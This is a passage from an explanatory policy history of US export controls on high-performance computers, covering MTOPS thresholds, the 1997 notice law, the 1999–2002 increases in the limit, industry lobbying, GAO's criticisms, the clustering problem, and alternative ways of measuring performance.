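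The Energy Department finished an assessment of the nuclear risks in June 1998, two and a half years after the rule. According to GAO's summary, China's nuclear programme stood to gain most from faster computers, particularly if a treaty banned all nuclear tests. Russia had less to gain because it had already tested so many weapons. India and Pakistan had tested weapons in May 1998, and the data from those tests might help them make better use of computers of 1,000 to 4,000 MTOPS.

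These findings do not settle what the threshold should have been. All the computer speeds that might help India and Pakistan are below the speed that the Stanford study judged already beyond control in 1995. If the study was right, officials would have learned more about the danger from an earlier assessment, but it would not have given them a threshold that could prevent it. It could still have helped them decide which laboratories and companies to watch.

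The Stanford authors' April 1998 follow-up, *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy*, tested whether the reasons for control still held. It discussed a proposal to judge each computer by the highest performance its owner could reach by adding processors, instead of by its speed when it left the factory. This would deal with secret upgrades, but it would also bring many small machines under control because they could be expanded. GAO recommended that the government study this option, along with physical changes to computers bound for Tier 3 countries that would prevent upgrades beyond the permitted level.

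### Exports after the rule

The rule greatly reduced the number of licences. According to GAO, Commerce approved 395 applications to export high-performance computers in fiscal 1995 and 42 in fiscal 1997. Applications fell less, from 459 to 125. Commerce refused one in fiscal 1995 and six in fiscal 1997, and exporters withdrew the rest. The approval rate fell from 86 to 34 per cent, probably because routine sales no longer needed a licence. GAO cautioned that the rule might not account for all of the change in exports.

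Between January 1996 and September 1997, 72 per cent of American exports of high-performance computers went to friendly countries in Tier 1. China bought 77 machines and India 19, all without individual licences. American companies shipped 23 computers of between 2,000 and 7,000 MTOPS to China without a licence in 1996 and 123 in 1997, and planned to ship another 434 in the first nine months of 1998.

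The government relied on the companies to know who these buyers were, but they often didn't know. One company told GAO that it used several resellers, though it had reported only one. It sold to foreign firms that resold the computers to customers it could not identify. Another company listed the purpose of several computers as "resale". Some officials and industry representatives doubted that companies could tell military buyers from civilian ones in China, because the necessary information was sometimes available only to the government.

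Two cases brought the problem to public attention. In the first, 17 American computers went illegally to a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory. On 31 July 1998 an IBM subsidiary, IBM East Europe/Asia, pleaded guilty to 17 export violations and received the maximum fine of $8.5 million. Under the 1996 rule, a sale to a weapons laboratory still required a licence, but the exporter now had to recognise that the buyer was a weapons laboratory.

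In the second case, a Hong Kong reseller sold a Sun Microsystems computer to a scientific institute in Beijing in December 1996. Before delivery, it was resold to a "Changsha Science and Technology Institute", and it arrived in Changsha in March 1997. The reseller told Sun that the Changsha institute was a college. After the Commerce Department enquired, China's trade ministry first denied any military connection, but later said that the real buyer was a company with military ties and that the institute did not exist. The computer returned to the United States in November 1997.

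Both sides of the argument could cite the Sun case. The computer changed hands twice without its maker's knowledge, much as the Stanford study had described. But officials traced it and Sun got it back, which suggests that computers of this class could be controlled at least partly. Under a single limit of 2,000 MTOPS for all Tier 3 buyers, officials would have reviewed the sale in advance. They would have seen the same misleading paperwork, but they could have checked the buyer's name against intelligence that Sun did not have.

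### What Congress required

Congress responded in the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 1998, which became law on 18 November 1997. Cochran told the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs that Congress had acted after learning that the Russian and Chinese nuclear weapons complexes had obtained American supercomputers. A later congressional summary wrongly attributes the law to the Cox report, which came from a House committee's investigation of China's acquisition of American technology. That report came out in May 1999, eighteen months after the law.

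Section 1211 of the act required exporters to notify Commerce before shipping any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a Tier 3 country. Commerce, Defense, State, Energy and the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency then had ten days to object. If any of them did, the exporter had to apply for a licence. Commerce issued the detailed regulations on 3 February 1998. Section 1212 ordered the President to give Congress a list of the computers above 2,000 MTOPS that American companies had exported since the 1996 rule.

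The notice procedure let the government use its own information to check sales that companies had been judging alone. It was much less burdensome than a licence application, but it had gaps. The Defense Department could comment only on buyers it knew something about, and in practice it treated unknown buyers as legitimate. A customer could also buy a computer that passed the review and later add processors rated below 2,000 MTOPS without further notice.

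Congress wrote into law a trigger of 2,000 MTOPS, the one figure that officials had been unable to explain. If the Stanford forecast was correct, computers almost four times as fast were already uncontrollable in 1997. The low figure did less harm as a trigger for notice than it would have as a limit on sales, but companies had to file more and more notices as ordinary servers became faster.

Section 1213 required Commerce to check on site every computer above 2,000 MTOPS exported to a Tier 3 country after the act became law. Commerce could not do this without the other government's consent. Even Britain, France and Germany did not let American officials make such checks, although they made their own and passed on the results. In June 1998 China agreed to some checks, but it treated American requests as non-binding, insisted that one of its own ministries carry out the check, and allowed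 none more than six months after a computer arrived. Commerce decided that the agreement did not cover computers shipped before 26 June 1998, or later licence-free sales to civilian buyers. By 12 November 1998 it had completed one check in China under the agreement.

Even a successful visit seldom established how the owner used the computer. Energy Department laboratory officials told GAO that the people who made the visits had no computer-specific training. Experts could learn more by examining the data on the machine, but this would be costly and intrusive.

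The act also changed how the threshold itself could rise. The President could replace the 2,000 MTOPS level for Tier 3, but first had to send Congress a report that addressed three subjects:

- how far computers between the old and new levels were available from other countries
- all the militarily significant uses to which buyers could put computers at those levels
- the effect of those uses on American national security.

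Officials had left much of this unanswered in 1995. The first subject was the kind of foreign availability that Commerce would dismiss as outdated a year later. However, the act did not require the President to prove that an increase was safe, or even that foreign companies sold comparable computers. He only had to submit a report that discussed all three subjects, and Congress would have had to pass another law to stop the increase.

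The new level could take effect only 180 days after the report. Accounts of the law sometimes confuse this wait with the act's separate 120-day period for removing a country from Tier 3. If computer speeds double every 18 months, they grow by about 26 per cent in 180 days, so a level that was right when the President reported it would be well out of date by the time exporters could use it. In October 2000 Congress cut the wait to 60 days, in which speeds would grow by about 8 per cent.

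## 1999 to 2002: five increases in thirty months and the computer industry's part in them

The Tier 3 limits of January 1996 lasted three and a half years. The United States then raised them five times between July 1999 and January 2002, four times under Clinton and once under George W. Bush. Over this period, the threshold above which an American company needed a licence to sell a computer to a civilian buyer in China or Russia rose from 7,000 to 190,000 MTOPS.

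By 1999 the old levels covered ordinary business machines. In the 21 months after the 1997 law, the government cleared 4,092 computers above 2,000 MTOPS for export to Tier 3, according to GAO's *Statutory Reporting Requirements for Computers Not Fully Addressed* (1999). Only 141 required a licence. China accounted for 1,924, compared with the 77 it had bought in about the same length of time after January 1996.

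Popular accounts often confuse the dates when new levels were announced with the dates when they took effect, so this table follows the rules Commerce issued after each announcement. All levels are in MTOPS.

| Announced | Old and new Tier 3 level | In force | Official reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 July 1999 | Civilian buyers: 7,000 to 12,300 | 3 August 1999 | Rapid advances in computer technology |
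| | Military buyers: 2,000 to 6,500 | 23 January 2000 | Computers up to 6,500 too widely sold to control |
| 1 February 2000 | Civilian buyers: 12,300 to 20,000 | 10 March 2000 | Continuing advances in the computer industry |
| | Military buyers: 6,500 to 12,500 | 14 August 2000 | The same |
| 3 August 2000 | All buyers: 28,000 (from 20,000 civilian, 12,500 military) | 13 October 2000 | Computers up to 28,000 widely available |
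| 10 January 2001 | All buyers: 28,000 to 85,000 | 19 January 2001 | Wide availability, including through clustering |
| 2 January 2002 | All buyers: 85,000 to 190,000 | 3 March 2002 | Wide availability |

The civilian increases took effect in 9 to 71 days. The first two military increases took more than six months. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revision of High Performance Computer Licensing Policy* (1999) explains that Commerce tied them to the trigger for advance notice, which was subject to the 180-day wait.

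Because of the wait, each new trigger was out of date almost as soon as it took effect. The 6,500 trigger took effect on 23 January 2000, and Clinton announced a higher one nine days later. The 12,500 trigger took effect on 14 August 2000, eleven days after he announced its replacement. The 28,000 trigger took effect on 26 February 2001, after the government had announced an increase to 85,000, and lasted 22 days.

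The Tier 2 limit rose from 10,000 MTOPS to 20,000, then to 33,000 and 45,000, and in January 2001 Clinton abolished it by merging Tier 2 into Tier 1. The Tier 4 limit did not change. Commerce's *2002 Report on Foreign Policy Export Controls* (2002) still gives it as 6 MTOPS, the level that had applied to Iran and Syria in 1994, although by then a single new server chip had about a thousand times that rating.

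### How fast the limit grew

The limit rose 974-fold, from 195 MTOPS in September 1993, when that was still the definition of a supercomputer, to 190,000 in January 2002. It doubled about every ten months (9.9 doublings in 99 months). The two limits applied to somewhat different kinds of sale, but the limit for Chinese buyers alone rose at about the same rate, from 260 MTOPS in February 1994 to 190,000 in March 2002, or 9.5 doublings in about 96 months.

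The civilian limit grew much faster towards the end, doubling roughly every six months between July 1999 and January 2002. Some of this was catching up. If the 7,000 limit of January 1996 had doubled every 18 months, it would have reached 56,000 by July 2000, twice the level Clinton announced that August. The last two increases, to 85,000 and then 190,000, took the limit past that trend, which would have reached about 71,000 by January 2001 and 112,000 by January 2002.

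### How officials chose a level

Officials started from the computers that manufacturers planned to sell. In the White House's *Press Briefing by Chief of Staff John Podesta, Commerce Secretary William Daley* (1999), on the July 1999 decision, Deputy Secretary of Defense John Hamre said the government had looked at what every American company would be producing over the next six, 12 and 18 months, and that the new rules would hold none of them back. Daley showed reporters a PlayStation, due on sale for the holiday season, and said the old rules would have controlled it. Podesta estimated that without a change, American companies could lose nearly $4 billion in sales over four years, but did not explain the figure.

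The new limits of 6,500 MTOPS for military buyers and 12,300 for civilian buyers were just above the ratings manufacturers expected for their upcoming machines. According to figures GAO collected from manufacturers that October, an eight-processor machine with Intel's Pentium III Xeon chip was already rated at 8,983 MTOPS, above the old civilian limit. Manufacturers expected the versions on sale in mid-2000 to reach 6,250 with four processors and 12,251 with eight.

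The 12,300 MTOPS limit was only 49 MTOPS above the performance of an expected product, but that product was a year away when Clinton announced the limit, and the civilian level rose to 20,000 before the product was due. Manufacturers were unlikely to run into the limit with that machine as long as the government kept to its schedule of reviews.

The difference between four-processor and eight-processor machines was also the reason for keeping separate military and civilian limits. Hamre said they differed in how buyers could configure them and maintain them after the sale. Long-term maintenance of the larger machines still let the government see how their owners used them, but he doubted that this would last and promised to review it. Thirteen months later the administration dropped the distinction. Commerce's Bureau of Export Administration explained in *Revisions to License Exception CTP*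 (2000) that chips, circuit boards and operating systems had improved and spread so much that an eight-processor system was no longer harder to get or assemble than one with four.

For the August 2000 increase, officials relied on manufacturers' forecasts for the next six months, so they set the limit at 28,000 MTOPS, just above the 26,000 MTOPS machine forecast for that period. According to GAO's *System for Controlling Exports of High Performance Computing Is Ineffective* (2000), companies expected to make their chips and systems in the tens of thousands a month.

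A server with four of Intel's new Itanium chips would fit under the 28,000 MTOPS limit, but one with eight would score about 47,000. The limit would therefore have applied to ordinary eight-processor servers as soon as manufacturers moved them to the new chip.

When Commerce raised the limit to 85,000 MTOPS, the Bureau of Export Administration's *Implementation of Presidential Announcement of January 10, 2001* (2001) cited the wide availability of computers, including the performance that buyers could get by clustering personal computers. Commerce named no comparable machine. The new limit was about a fifth above the 70,000 MTOPS that its advisers had reported for clusters of readily available parts. Commerce may have based the limit on that figure, but it published no calculation.

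In May 2000 GAO told a Senate committee that the executive branch had relaxed controls based on manufacturers' forecasts of their next mass-produced chips rather than actual sales. Officials had to rely on some forecasting because, with a six-month wait ahead, changes based on sales figures would always have come too late. But the companies supplying the forecasts stood to gain from a higher limit, so there was good reason to check their forecasts.

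### Industry pressure and the case against an automatic rule

The computer industry lobbied throughout this period. At the July 1999 briefing, a reporter pointed out that this was the third time the administration had raised the levels after a "hue and cry" from the industry. Podesta said congressional leaders had also organised letters urging the White House to act, because the existing rules would not last beyond the end of the year. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, had asked for the February 2000 increase. It praised the increase as "a temporary reprieve" and hoped for more (CCIA, 2000).

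Companies argued that foreign rivals would take their customers. An industry spokesman told Computerworld (*ITI pushes further export control relaxation*) that the number of foreign competitors had doubled to ten between 1998 and 1999. The number of competitors is a poor measure of their sales, however, and the 1998 Stanford study found that American companies and their foreign partners still overwhelmingly dominated the market for medium and large computers.

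The industry also wanted more certainty, which an indexed threshold could provide. A reporter asked whether the government would tie the limit to some published measure, such as the fastest computer in America. Podesta had already said he wanted to work with Congress on an approach that did not rely on "ad hoc judgments". Hamre firmly opposed indexing. He said the national security agencies had opposed "an automatic indexing mechanism" because people needed to judge what each advance in computing meant for security. He preferred a review every six months.

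Clinton adopted Hamre's approach. In a letter to Congress, Clinton (1999) ordered the Secretaries of Commerce and Defense to review the levels after six months and every six months after that. The administration kept closely to this schedule, and its next three announcements came seven, six and five months apart. The next increase, under Bush, took another year. In July 1999 the Clinton administration also told exporters that the Tier 2 limit would probably rise to between 32,000 and 36,000 in six months, and it rose to 33,000.

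So regular reviews could keep the limit changing without an automatic rule. But Hamre's main argument for them was that officials would weigh the effect on security each time. The President's required reports to Congress should have contained that judgement, but GAO found very little of it in them.

### What the President told Congress

GAO accepted that Clinton's July 1999 report covered two of the three subjects that the 1997 law required, foreign supply and military uses. On the third, the effect on American security, the White House discussed the economic importance of a strong American computer industry, but not what might happen if other countries used computers of 2,000 to 6,500 MTOPS for military work. The report also did not mention the Energy Department's study of the nuclear risks, which had been finished a year earlier.

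The report argued that computers of every speed had significant military uses, so no limit could separate harmless machines from dangerous ones. It acknowledged that the administration would have wanted to control the computers it was releasing if they had not been so widely available. The justification for the new levels therefore depended on what "widely available" meant, but the White House did not define its key terms or explain how it had applied them. GAO said it could not assess the justification as a result.

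The reports of February and August 2000 had more serious gaps. The law required the President to address all military uses of computers at the new levels. By GAO's count, the 1998 Stanford study included 172 military applications that had been run on computers of up to 28,000 MTOPS, but the August report mentioned 22. The Defense Department agency that wrote this part had picked three of the study's ten categories, and its officials told GAO that they lacked the resources to do their own review.

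Most of the 172 applications ran on computers that civilian buyers could already get without a licence, so the total overstates what was at stake in August 2000. Only 47 ran on machines between 20,000 and 28,000 MTOPS. Those were the obvious ones to examine before raising the civilian limit from 20,000 to 28,000, although the Stanford paper warned that the speed of the computer someone had used was only a rough guide to the speed the job required.

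GAO had given Congress some examples in its May 2000 testimony. One group of applications, at 8,000 to 9,000 MTOPS, included software for shipboard infrared systems that search for and track targets. The February decision released computers of that speed to military buyers in Russia and China. Engineers had also designed submarines using a 21,000 MTOPS machine, which was just above the new civilian limit. The 1995 Stanford study had called for strict control of some research applications at 20,000 MTOPS or more. The August decision went above that level, with no explanation of why the advice no longer held.

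Both reports in 2000 argued that most countries had little experience in military computing and were unlikely to divert fast computers to military use. They made exceptions for Russia and China, which they said had the expertise to use such computers for submarines and advanced aircraft, but they did not assess what this meant for the United States. They did not mention India, where GAO had identified organisations that used fast computers for military purposes. The reports again relied on the 1998 study for these statements, although it had obtained few answers on this point.

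### The Power Mac G4

The best-known example of a threshold catching a consumer product was Apple's Power Mac G4, a desktop computer launched later in the summer of 1999. Manufacturers' estimates in GAO's 1999 report put the 400 MHz version of its Motorola chip at 2,469 MTOPS. TechJunkie's figure of 2,775 for the 450 MHz model is consistent with that estimate, since the chip runs an eighth faster. Both were above the 2,000 MTOPS level that applied to military buyers and to advance notice.

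At the G4's launch, Apple's head, Steve Jobs, said that the government classed it as a supercomputer and that "we are prohibited from exporting it to over 50 nations worldwide" (quoted in Freethink's *When the Mac was a "munition"*). Apple's television advertisement showed tanks surrounding the computer and called Pentium PCs "harmless".

Apple could sell a G4 to a civilian buyer in any of the roughly fifty Tier 3 countries after ten days' notice, unless an agency objected. Sales to military buyers and weapons programmes required a licence. The seven Tier 4 countries faced a near-total ban, but their 6 MTOPS limit also ruled out computers far slower than the G4. The G4 was legally a dual-use product under the Commerce Department's rules, not a munition licensed by the State Department.

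Other computers besides Apple's also exceeded the threshold. AMD's 700 MHz Athlon chip, made for ordinary PCs, was rated at 2,130 MTOPS. A single 733 MHz Pentium III was below the threshold at 1,710 MTOPS, but a computer with two of them reached 3,177.

The procedure could still be a nuisance for a company selling thousands of desktops. Apple had to file a notice before each sale to a Tier 3 country and a report afterwards. Commerce was also supposed to check each computer on site, which made little sense for desktops.

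The G4 was no longer over the limit from 23 January 2000, when the military and notice levels rose to 6,500 MTOPS. According to TechJunkie, it had been over the limit for about four months. Tom's Hardware's *Apple made marketing gold from the Power Mac G4 supercomputer export ban* states that Clinton's administration raised the threshold in January 2000, but Clinton had announced the increase on 1 July 1999, before Apple launched the G4. The report went to Congress on 26 July, which began a 180-day wait. Under the 60-day wait that Congress adopted the following year, the new level would have taken effect in late September 1999.

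### The decision to go to 190,000

The last increase of the period began in August 2001, when the Computer Coalition for Responsible Exports, an alliance of American computer companies and trade associations, wrote to Commerce asking it to raise the 85,000 MTOPS limit. Defense Department officials who worked on the President's report later told GAO that industry representatives had said to them that servers with 32 Itanium processors would flood the market in early 2002, that China was the important market in the long term, and that foreign competitors would capture the market if the limit stayed where it was.

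In his report of 28 December 2001, President Bush accepted the forecast and predicted that these servers, which came close to 190,000 MTOPS, would be widely available from American and foreign companies by early 2002. He named ten manufacturers: Bull, Compaq, Dell, Fujitsu-Siemens, Hitachi, Hewlett-Packard, IBM, Mitsubishi, NEC and Unisys. He announced the new limit on 2 January 2002.

GAO then asked the ten companies, which Commerce had not done. As of May 2002, only Unisys was producing such a server. Others planned to introduce one in 2003 or later, or had no plans to make one. Company representatives said there was neither the software nor the demand for such a powerful machine. A market research firm had recorded no shipments of 32-processor Itanium servers in the first quarter of 2002. IT World Canada reported that Hewlett-Packard, the chip's biggest backer, had not yet released an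 Itanium server with more than 16 processors.

Unisys was the only manufacturer ready to use the new limit, and it had helped lead the campaign for it. Its director of government affairs co-chaired the coalition that had written the letter. This does not prove that the company shaped the request for its own benefit, since the other co-chairman led a council representing the leading American suppliers.

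Commerce did not test the computer industry's claims with a formal study of foreign availability. Its officials told GAO that this was because industry had made its case informally, and senior officials also said that the department lacked the resources. Instead, they had met with industry and other agencies and looked at the manufacturers' websites. By contrast, when makers of semiconductor equipment claimed that foreign rivals were supplying controlled destinations, Commerce had rejected their case even though they provided evidence of actual sales.

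The sales at risk were small. In 2001 Commerce received 16 licence applications for computers at or above 85,000 MTOPS and approved all but one. Six of the approved sales were to China. Japan, the other leading exporter, sold no computers of this class to China, Russia or India that year. GAO concluded that losing these sales would not seriously hurt American manufacturers.

The small number of applications is weaker evidence against the industry's case than it looks, because some customers may have avoided American machines that needed a licence, and the industry's argument was about future demand. But companies that applied were very likely to get a licence, which also weakens the industry's case, because it means the burden of the control was mostly delay and paperwork. The limit was therefore stopping few sales, although licensing did let officials attach conditions to them.

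The limit rose more than fifteenfold, from 12,300 to 190,000 MTOPS. Faster chips account for less than half of that rise, measured in doublings. The eight-processor machine behind the 12,300 limit used a chip of 1,750 MTOPS, and the Itanium, at 6,132, was 3.5 times as fast. The remaining factor of 4.4 arose because officials treated a 32-processor server as the ordinary commercial machine. In 1999 and 2000 they had used machines with four or eight processors, which companies actually sold in large numbers.

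Defense officials told GAO that the administration had set the threshold based on the market and its view of what it could control, not on military applications. Defense's data showed that computers of up to 190,000 MTOPS met 98 per cent of its computing needs. The department had no inventory of its security-related applications, and its officials thought that one would be of doubtful value and perhaps impossible to make.

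The December report assessed the security risk less fully than the flawed reports of 2000. It argued that fast computers would be of little or no value to countries that lacked the knowledge to use them for military purposes, but omitted the earlier statements that Russia and China had this knowledge. It also omitted some recent government warnings. In April 2001 the Energy Department had concluded that computers with an effective performance of 10,000 MTOPS or more would be of significant use to China's nuclear weapons designers. The Defense Intelligence Agency had warned that weapons programmes using fast computers would need fewer tests and fewer large factories, which would make them harder to detect.

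### How Commerce and State replied

Commerce rejected GAO's findings. Commerce Secretary Donald Evans wrote that the administration had carried out a thorough review, with advice from Defense and State, talks with other Wassenaar members and an analysis of computers available worldwide. GAO had asked for documents supporting that analysis and received none. Commerce admitted that the market for 32-processor servers "may not have materialized as quickly as anticipated", but argued that this did not matter because Itanium chips and clustering equipment together made high performance widely available, whether or not anyone sold it in a single machine.

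It also denied that the coalition's letter was the only cause of the review, saying that most Wassenaar members wanted to stop controlling computers altogether and that the administration wanted to keep its rules up to date. GAO replied that the Commerce and Defense officials who prepared the report had confirmed that the letter prompted the formal change. Both accounts may be true, since pressure from abroad could have made officials more receptive to the letter.

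State more candidly accepted that the analysis had gaps, but said they did not change the main conclusion that clustering had made fast computers impossible to control. It argued that most nuclear and weapons design work could run on uncontrolled computers, only slightly more slowly. GAO pointed out that the President had not given this as his reason for the increase, and that an October 2001 Defense study had reached a different conclusion about clustering.

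State and GAO also disagreed about the 98 per cent figure. GAO thought the administration should carefully study the consequences before releasing computers able to do nearly all of the American military's computing. State complained that GAO had not considered the figure's implications for the remaining controls. If 98 per cent of military computing ran below the limit, a licence requirement above it could protect very little. Both points are reasonable, and they suggest that the administration needed to explain either why it was releasing so much or why it still controlled the rest.

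GAO suggested that Congress require the administration to comply fully with the reporting laws before changing the limit again. GAO lists the suggestion as closed and not implemented.

### The split from Wassenaar

The Wassenaar members agreed on 1 December 2000 to raise the computer level on their common list to 28,000 MTOPS. Commerce took fifteen months to add that level to the American list, as the Bureau of Export Administration's *Implementation of the Wassenaar Arrangement List of Dual-Use Items Revisions* (2002) shows. The delay had little effect on American exporters, because the licence exception already let them ship much faster computers. The new list level took effect on 5 March 2002, two days after the exception's limit for Tier 3 rose to 190,000 MTOPS.

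Bush had made that increase without first getting the other members' consent. American companies could now sell a 100,000 MTOPS computer to China without a licence, while competitors in countries that applied the common level could need one. The industry had asked for the increase because it feared foreign competition, and GAO concluded that the increase gave American exporters the advantage.

Commerce maintained that the United States had not departed from the common level, because its control threshold was still 28,000 MTOPS and 190,000 was only the upper limit of a licence exception. The arrangement had a precedent in October 2000, when the American list level was 6,500 MTOPS and the exception for Tier 3 went up to 28,000. But that limit was 4.3 times the list level, and the new one was 6.8 times. GAO replied that an exporter below 190,000 needed no licence, whatever Commerce called the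 limit, and that some other members had no such exceptions in their rules. State Department officials and official documents confirmed that other members had complained.

Many of those members wanted looser controls. At the Wassenaar meeting in December 2001, the European Union proposed removing the MTOPS limit for computers. The United States refused, partly because the 1997 law required it to use MTOPS, and asked the other members to accept a limit of 190,000 MTOPS instead. They had not agreed when Bush announced the American increase a few weeks later. State Department officials feared that acting alone would make it harder to win consensus at Wassenaar on other important export controls.

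## 2000 to 2005: linked computers and the search for a better measure

Buyers in Tier 3 countries could exceed the limit by linking many small computers that needed no licence into a cluster, and the CTP formula did not count computers on an ordinary network as one machine. In May 1999 the Information Systems Technical Advisory Committee, a group of industry and government specialists that advised Commerce on computer controls, reported that people had built clusters of up to about 70,000 MTOPS from readily available parts. The limit for civilian buyers in Tier 3 was then 7,000 MTOPS, and it had risen to only 28,000 by December 2000, when GAO reviewed the problem and called the controls ineffective.

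Raising the limit could not solve this, because people building clusters bought computers far below it, whether it was 28,000 or 70,000 MTOPS. A higher limit did free more single machines from control, and many of these worked better than a cluster with the same nominal speed. Officials and manufacturers were also losing confidence in the MTOPS ratings.

### Clusters compared with single machines

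Much of the evidence that clusters worked came from American nuclear weapons laboratories. In February 2000 an analysis by Lawrence Livermore found that linking computers added only 10 to 30 per cent to their cost. The necessary software was widely available, some of it free on the internet, and universities around the world taught the programming. Livermore warned that ignoring clusters led to "a false sense of security". Officials at Los Alamos, also a weapons laboratory, told GAO that China and India had the expertise to build clusters. One Indian organisation on Commerce's list of buyers linked to weapons programmes was already advertising its own cluster design.

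Senator Robert Bennett gave a more extreme example at a hearing in March 2001, recorded in the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs' *High Performance Computer Export Controls* (2001). Juno Online Services, an internet provider, had just announced that it might use its subscribers' idle home computers to work on a single problem. The company thought the machines together would outperform the world's fastest supercomputer. Bennett pointed out that a foreign government might gain access to such a network without importing a computer.

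However, a cluster of 70,000 MTOPS was less useful than a single machine with that rating. Livermore estimated that clusters of ordinary parts performed at best about a third as well as the best purpose-built parallel computers. If this holds for machines with the same rating, a 70,000 MTOPS cluster could do at most the work of a single machine rated at about 23,000. That is above both Tier 3 limits of February 2000 but below the 28,000 limit that took effect in October. GAO did not explain how the 70,000 figure was calculated, and it warned against simply multiplying one computer's rating by the number in the cluster. Its comparison of 70,000 with 28,000 therefore probably exaggerates how far clusters had overtaken the limit.

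Los Alamos officials also said that clusters were harder to run than to build. A large computing centre has to schedule hundreds of jobs and move data between processors, disks and archives. Manufacturers' own machines came with software that did this automatically, but the owner of a home-made cluster had to do it by hand. Livermore thought this would be less of an obstacle in China and India, where skilled labour was cheap and plentiful.

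Some problems are unsuited to clusters because programmers cannot divide them into parts for many computers to work on at once. Jeffrey Phillips, a GAO analyst, told the Senate hearing that researchers can usually wait longer for a result, but battlefield command systems need theirs immediately. Clusters therefore undermined the controls on weapons design more than those on operational uses.

In October 2001 a Defense Department study concluded that clusters did not match the overall performance of the single machines American companies sold, and that foreign use of clusters did not justify removing controls from every class of high-performance computer. GAO found in 2002 that the department was divided. The offices responsible for science and for technology security believed countries of concern could use commercial technology to build clusters above 190,000 MTOPS, while the Defense Intelligence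 Agency and the Defense Technology Security Administration believed these countries still faced significant obstacles.

The State Department thought that clustering had made fast computers impossible to control. It pointed out that Los Alamos and Livermore were moving from large central computers to networks of ordinary workstations. These laboratories could have had any computer they wanted, so their choice is good evidence that such networks can be used for weapons design, though weaker evidence that a foreign laboratory without the same expert staff could use them that way.

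The two sides disagreed less than they seemed to. State accepted that clusters ran a few kinds of calculation badly, and the October study objected only to releasing every class of machine. Both positions suggest controlling the machines that clusters could not replace, but a single MTOPS limit could not separate those machines from the rest.

### What was wrong with the ratings

In December 1997 the Defense Department brought together officials, academics and industry representatives to judge whether CTP still worked. They found that it was adequate for a single computing element, but that a whole system's actual performance could differ from its rating by up to a factor of two because manufacturers now used such varied designs. They expected the error to grow and recommended re-examining any measure every two years.

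Officials raised the civilian limit three times between July 1999 and August 2000, by factors of 1.8, 1.6 and 1.4. Each factor was smaller than the possible error in a machine's rating, so officials were adjusting the limit more finely than they could measure the computers.

By 2000 the government and industry experts GAO consulted agreed that MTOPS was no longer a valid measure. The formula did not account for how quickly a processor could fetch data from memory, or how fast data moved between the parts of the machine. A processor does no useful work while it waits for data, however high its theoretical speed.

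The rating depended on how much a processor could do in each cycle as well as on its clock rate, the number of cycles it completes each second. This is why the Power Mac's 400 MHz chip had a higher rating than a 733 MHz Pentium III. GAO therefore overstated the role of clock rate when it wrote that the rating depended on it heavily, "if not exclusively". The rating's neglect of memory and connections was a more serious fault than its dependence on clock rate.

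### Other ways to set the limit

In a May 2000 paper, the advisory committee examined three alternatives. That December, GAO described these and nine other ideas but did not assess whether any of them would work.

The simplest alternative to MTOPS was to count processors. Commerce might, for example, require a licence for any computer with eight or more. Manufacturers would no longer have to calculate ratings, and officials would not have to change the rule whenever chips became faster. But committee members said that a count was no more accurate than MTOPS, that experts did not agree on what a processor was, and that unusually powerful processors would need exceptions. A limit of eight processors would have controlled a server with eight Pentium III Xeons, rated at 8,983 MTOPS, but not a faster server with four Itanium chips, rated at 23,731 MTOPS.

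The committee quickly rejected power dissipation, a measure that Japan used to assess the environmental effects of computers. This measure compared watts per MTOPS with the size of the computer's case. Two equally fast machines could get different results if their cases, power supplies or disk drives differed. The measure also relied on MTOPS, the rating that the committee was trying to replace.

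The committee also considered Linpack, the standard speed test. The committee knew that the score depended on the operating system, but recommended studying the test further because it might suit machines above 100,000 MTOPS. Some industry representatives told GAO that companies would never agree on which test to use.

Officials could also have rated each computer at its largest possible configuration, an option discussed in the 1998 Stanford study. A server sold with one Itanium but room for four would then have counted as 23,731 MTOPS instead of 6,132. Critics objected that owners could still link several computers or replace the chips with faster next-generation ones. They also doubted that officials could apply the rule consistently or that industry would accept it.

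Livermore's analysis described setting the limit at the speed of clusters that buyers could build from ordinary parts, at the time about 50,000 to 70,000 MTOPS, and raising it as chips and networks improved. This would have ended the inconsistency of controlling single machines that were slower than clusters anyone could build. Critics said the method gave officials no repeatable way to choose the level.

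This is the idea the government came closest to adopting. Stephen Lord of GAO told the Senate hearing that the Defense Department had arrived at the 85,000 limit of January 2001 by projecting what Tier 3 countries could achieve with clusters by the end of that year. His team had not examined the department's assumptions in detail. Senator Fred Thompson, who chaired the hearing, objected that the new limit was already higher than the 70,000 that clusters of ordinary parts could reach. If clusters performed only a third as well as single machines of the same rating, the limit also released machines much more powerful than a buyer could match with a cluster.

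Two further ideas dealt with clusters more directly. The first was to control the switches and interface cards that linked computers, but companies around the world already made them cheaply. The second, under discussion in the Defense Department, was to control computers according to how fast data moved between the processor and main memory. This would have singled out traditional supercomputers from companies such as Cray, NEC and Fujitsu, which could solve military problems that clusters could not.

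Industry experts estimated the total market for these machines at about 300 a year. That is near the bottom of the range that manufacturers had told the Stanford researchers they could track, so a control of this kind might have been practical if Japan had joined. The department was still reviewing the idea and gave GAO no further details.

### Two proposals for an indexed threshold

Sandia, the third of the weapons laboratories, proposed a threshold tied to actual sales. Every six months, or when industry petitioned, the Secretary of Commerce would consult other agencies and determine which American microprocessors had entered mass production in the previous 180 days. The Secretary would have 30 days to decide. Commerce would then set the limit at a multiple of one such chip's performance.

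GAO's description of Sandia's proposal does not specify the multiple, but using eight shows how the rule would have worked. The fastest mass-market chip in August 2000 was rated at about 3,500 MTOPS. Eight times that is about 28,000, the limit the President chose that month. When the Itanium entered mass production at 6,132 MTOPS, the limit would have risen to about 49,000, just enough to cover an eight-processor Itanium server, rated at about 47,000. A multiple of eight would have released ordinary eight-processor machines from control in each new generation, much as a limit on the number of processors would have.

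Sandia added a test to make sure a product was a normal commercial one. A company would have to sell a certain number of the computers in the United States, and perhaps in Tier 1, before it could export them freely to Tiers 2 and 3. Sandia suggested starting with 100, 500 or more sales. Commerce could still require exporters to Tier 3 to document how the buyer would use the machine.

The rule needed production figures for chips and sales figures for computers. Both would be held by the manufacturers, who would benefit from a higher limit. Experts told GAO they doubted such data would be reliable. Even so, Commerce could have checked past sales more easily than the forecasts it was using. A sales test would also have delayed the increase to 190,000 MTOPS, since the servers that prompted it were not yet selling.

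Some industry representatives doubted that the government could keep up with the market even under this rule. If a chip entered mass production just after one review, the next decision could be about seven months away, unless a company petitioned sooner. If speeds double every 18 months, they grow by about 31 per cent in seven months.

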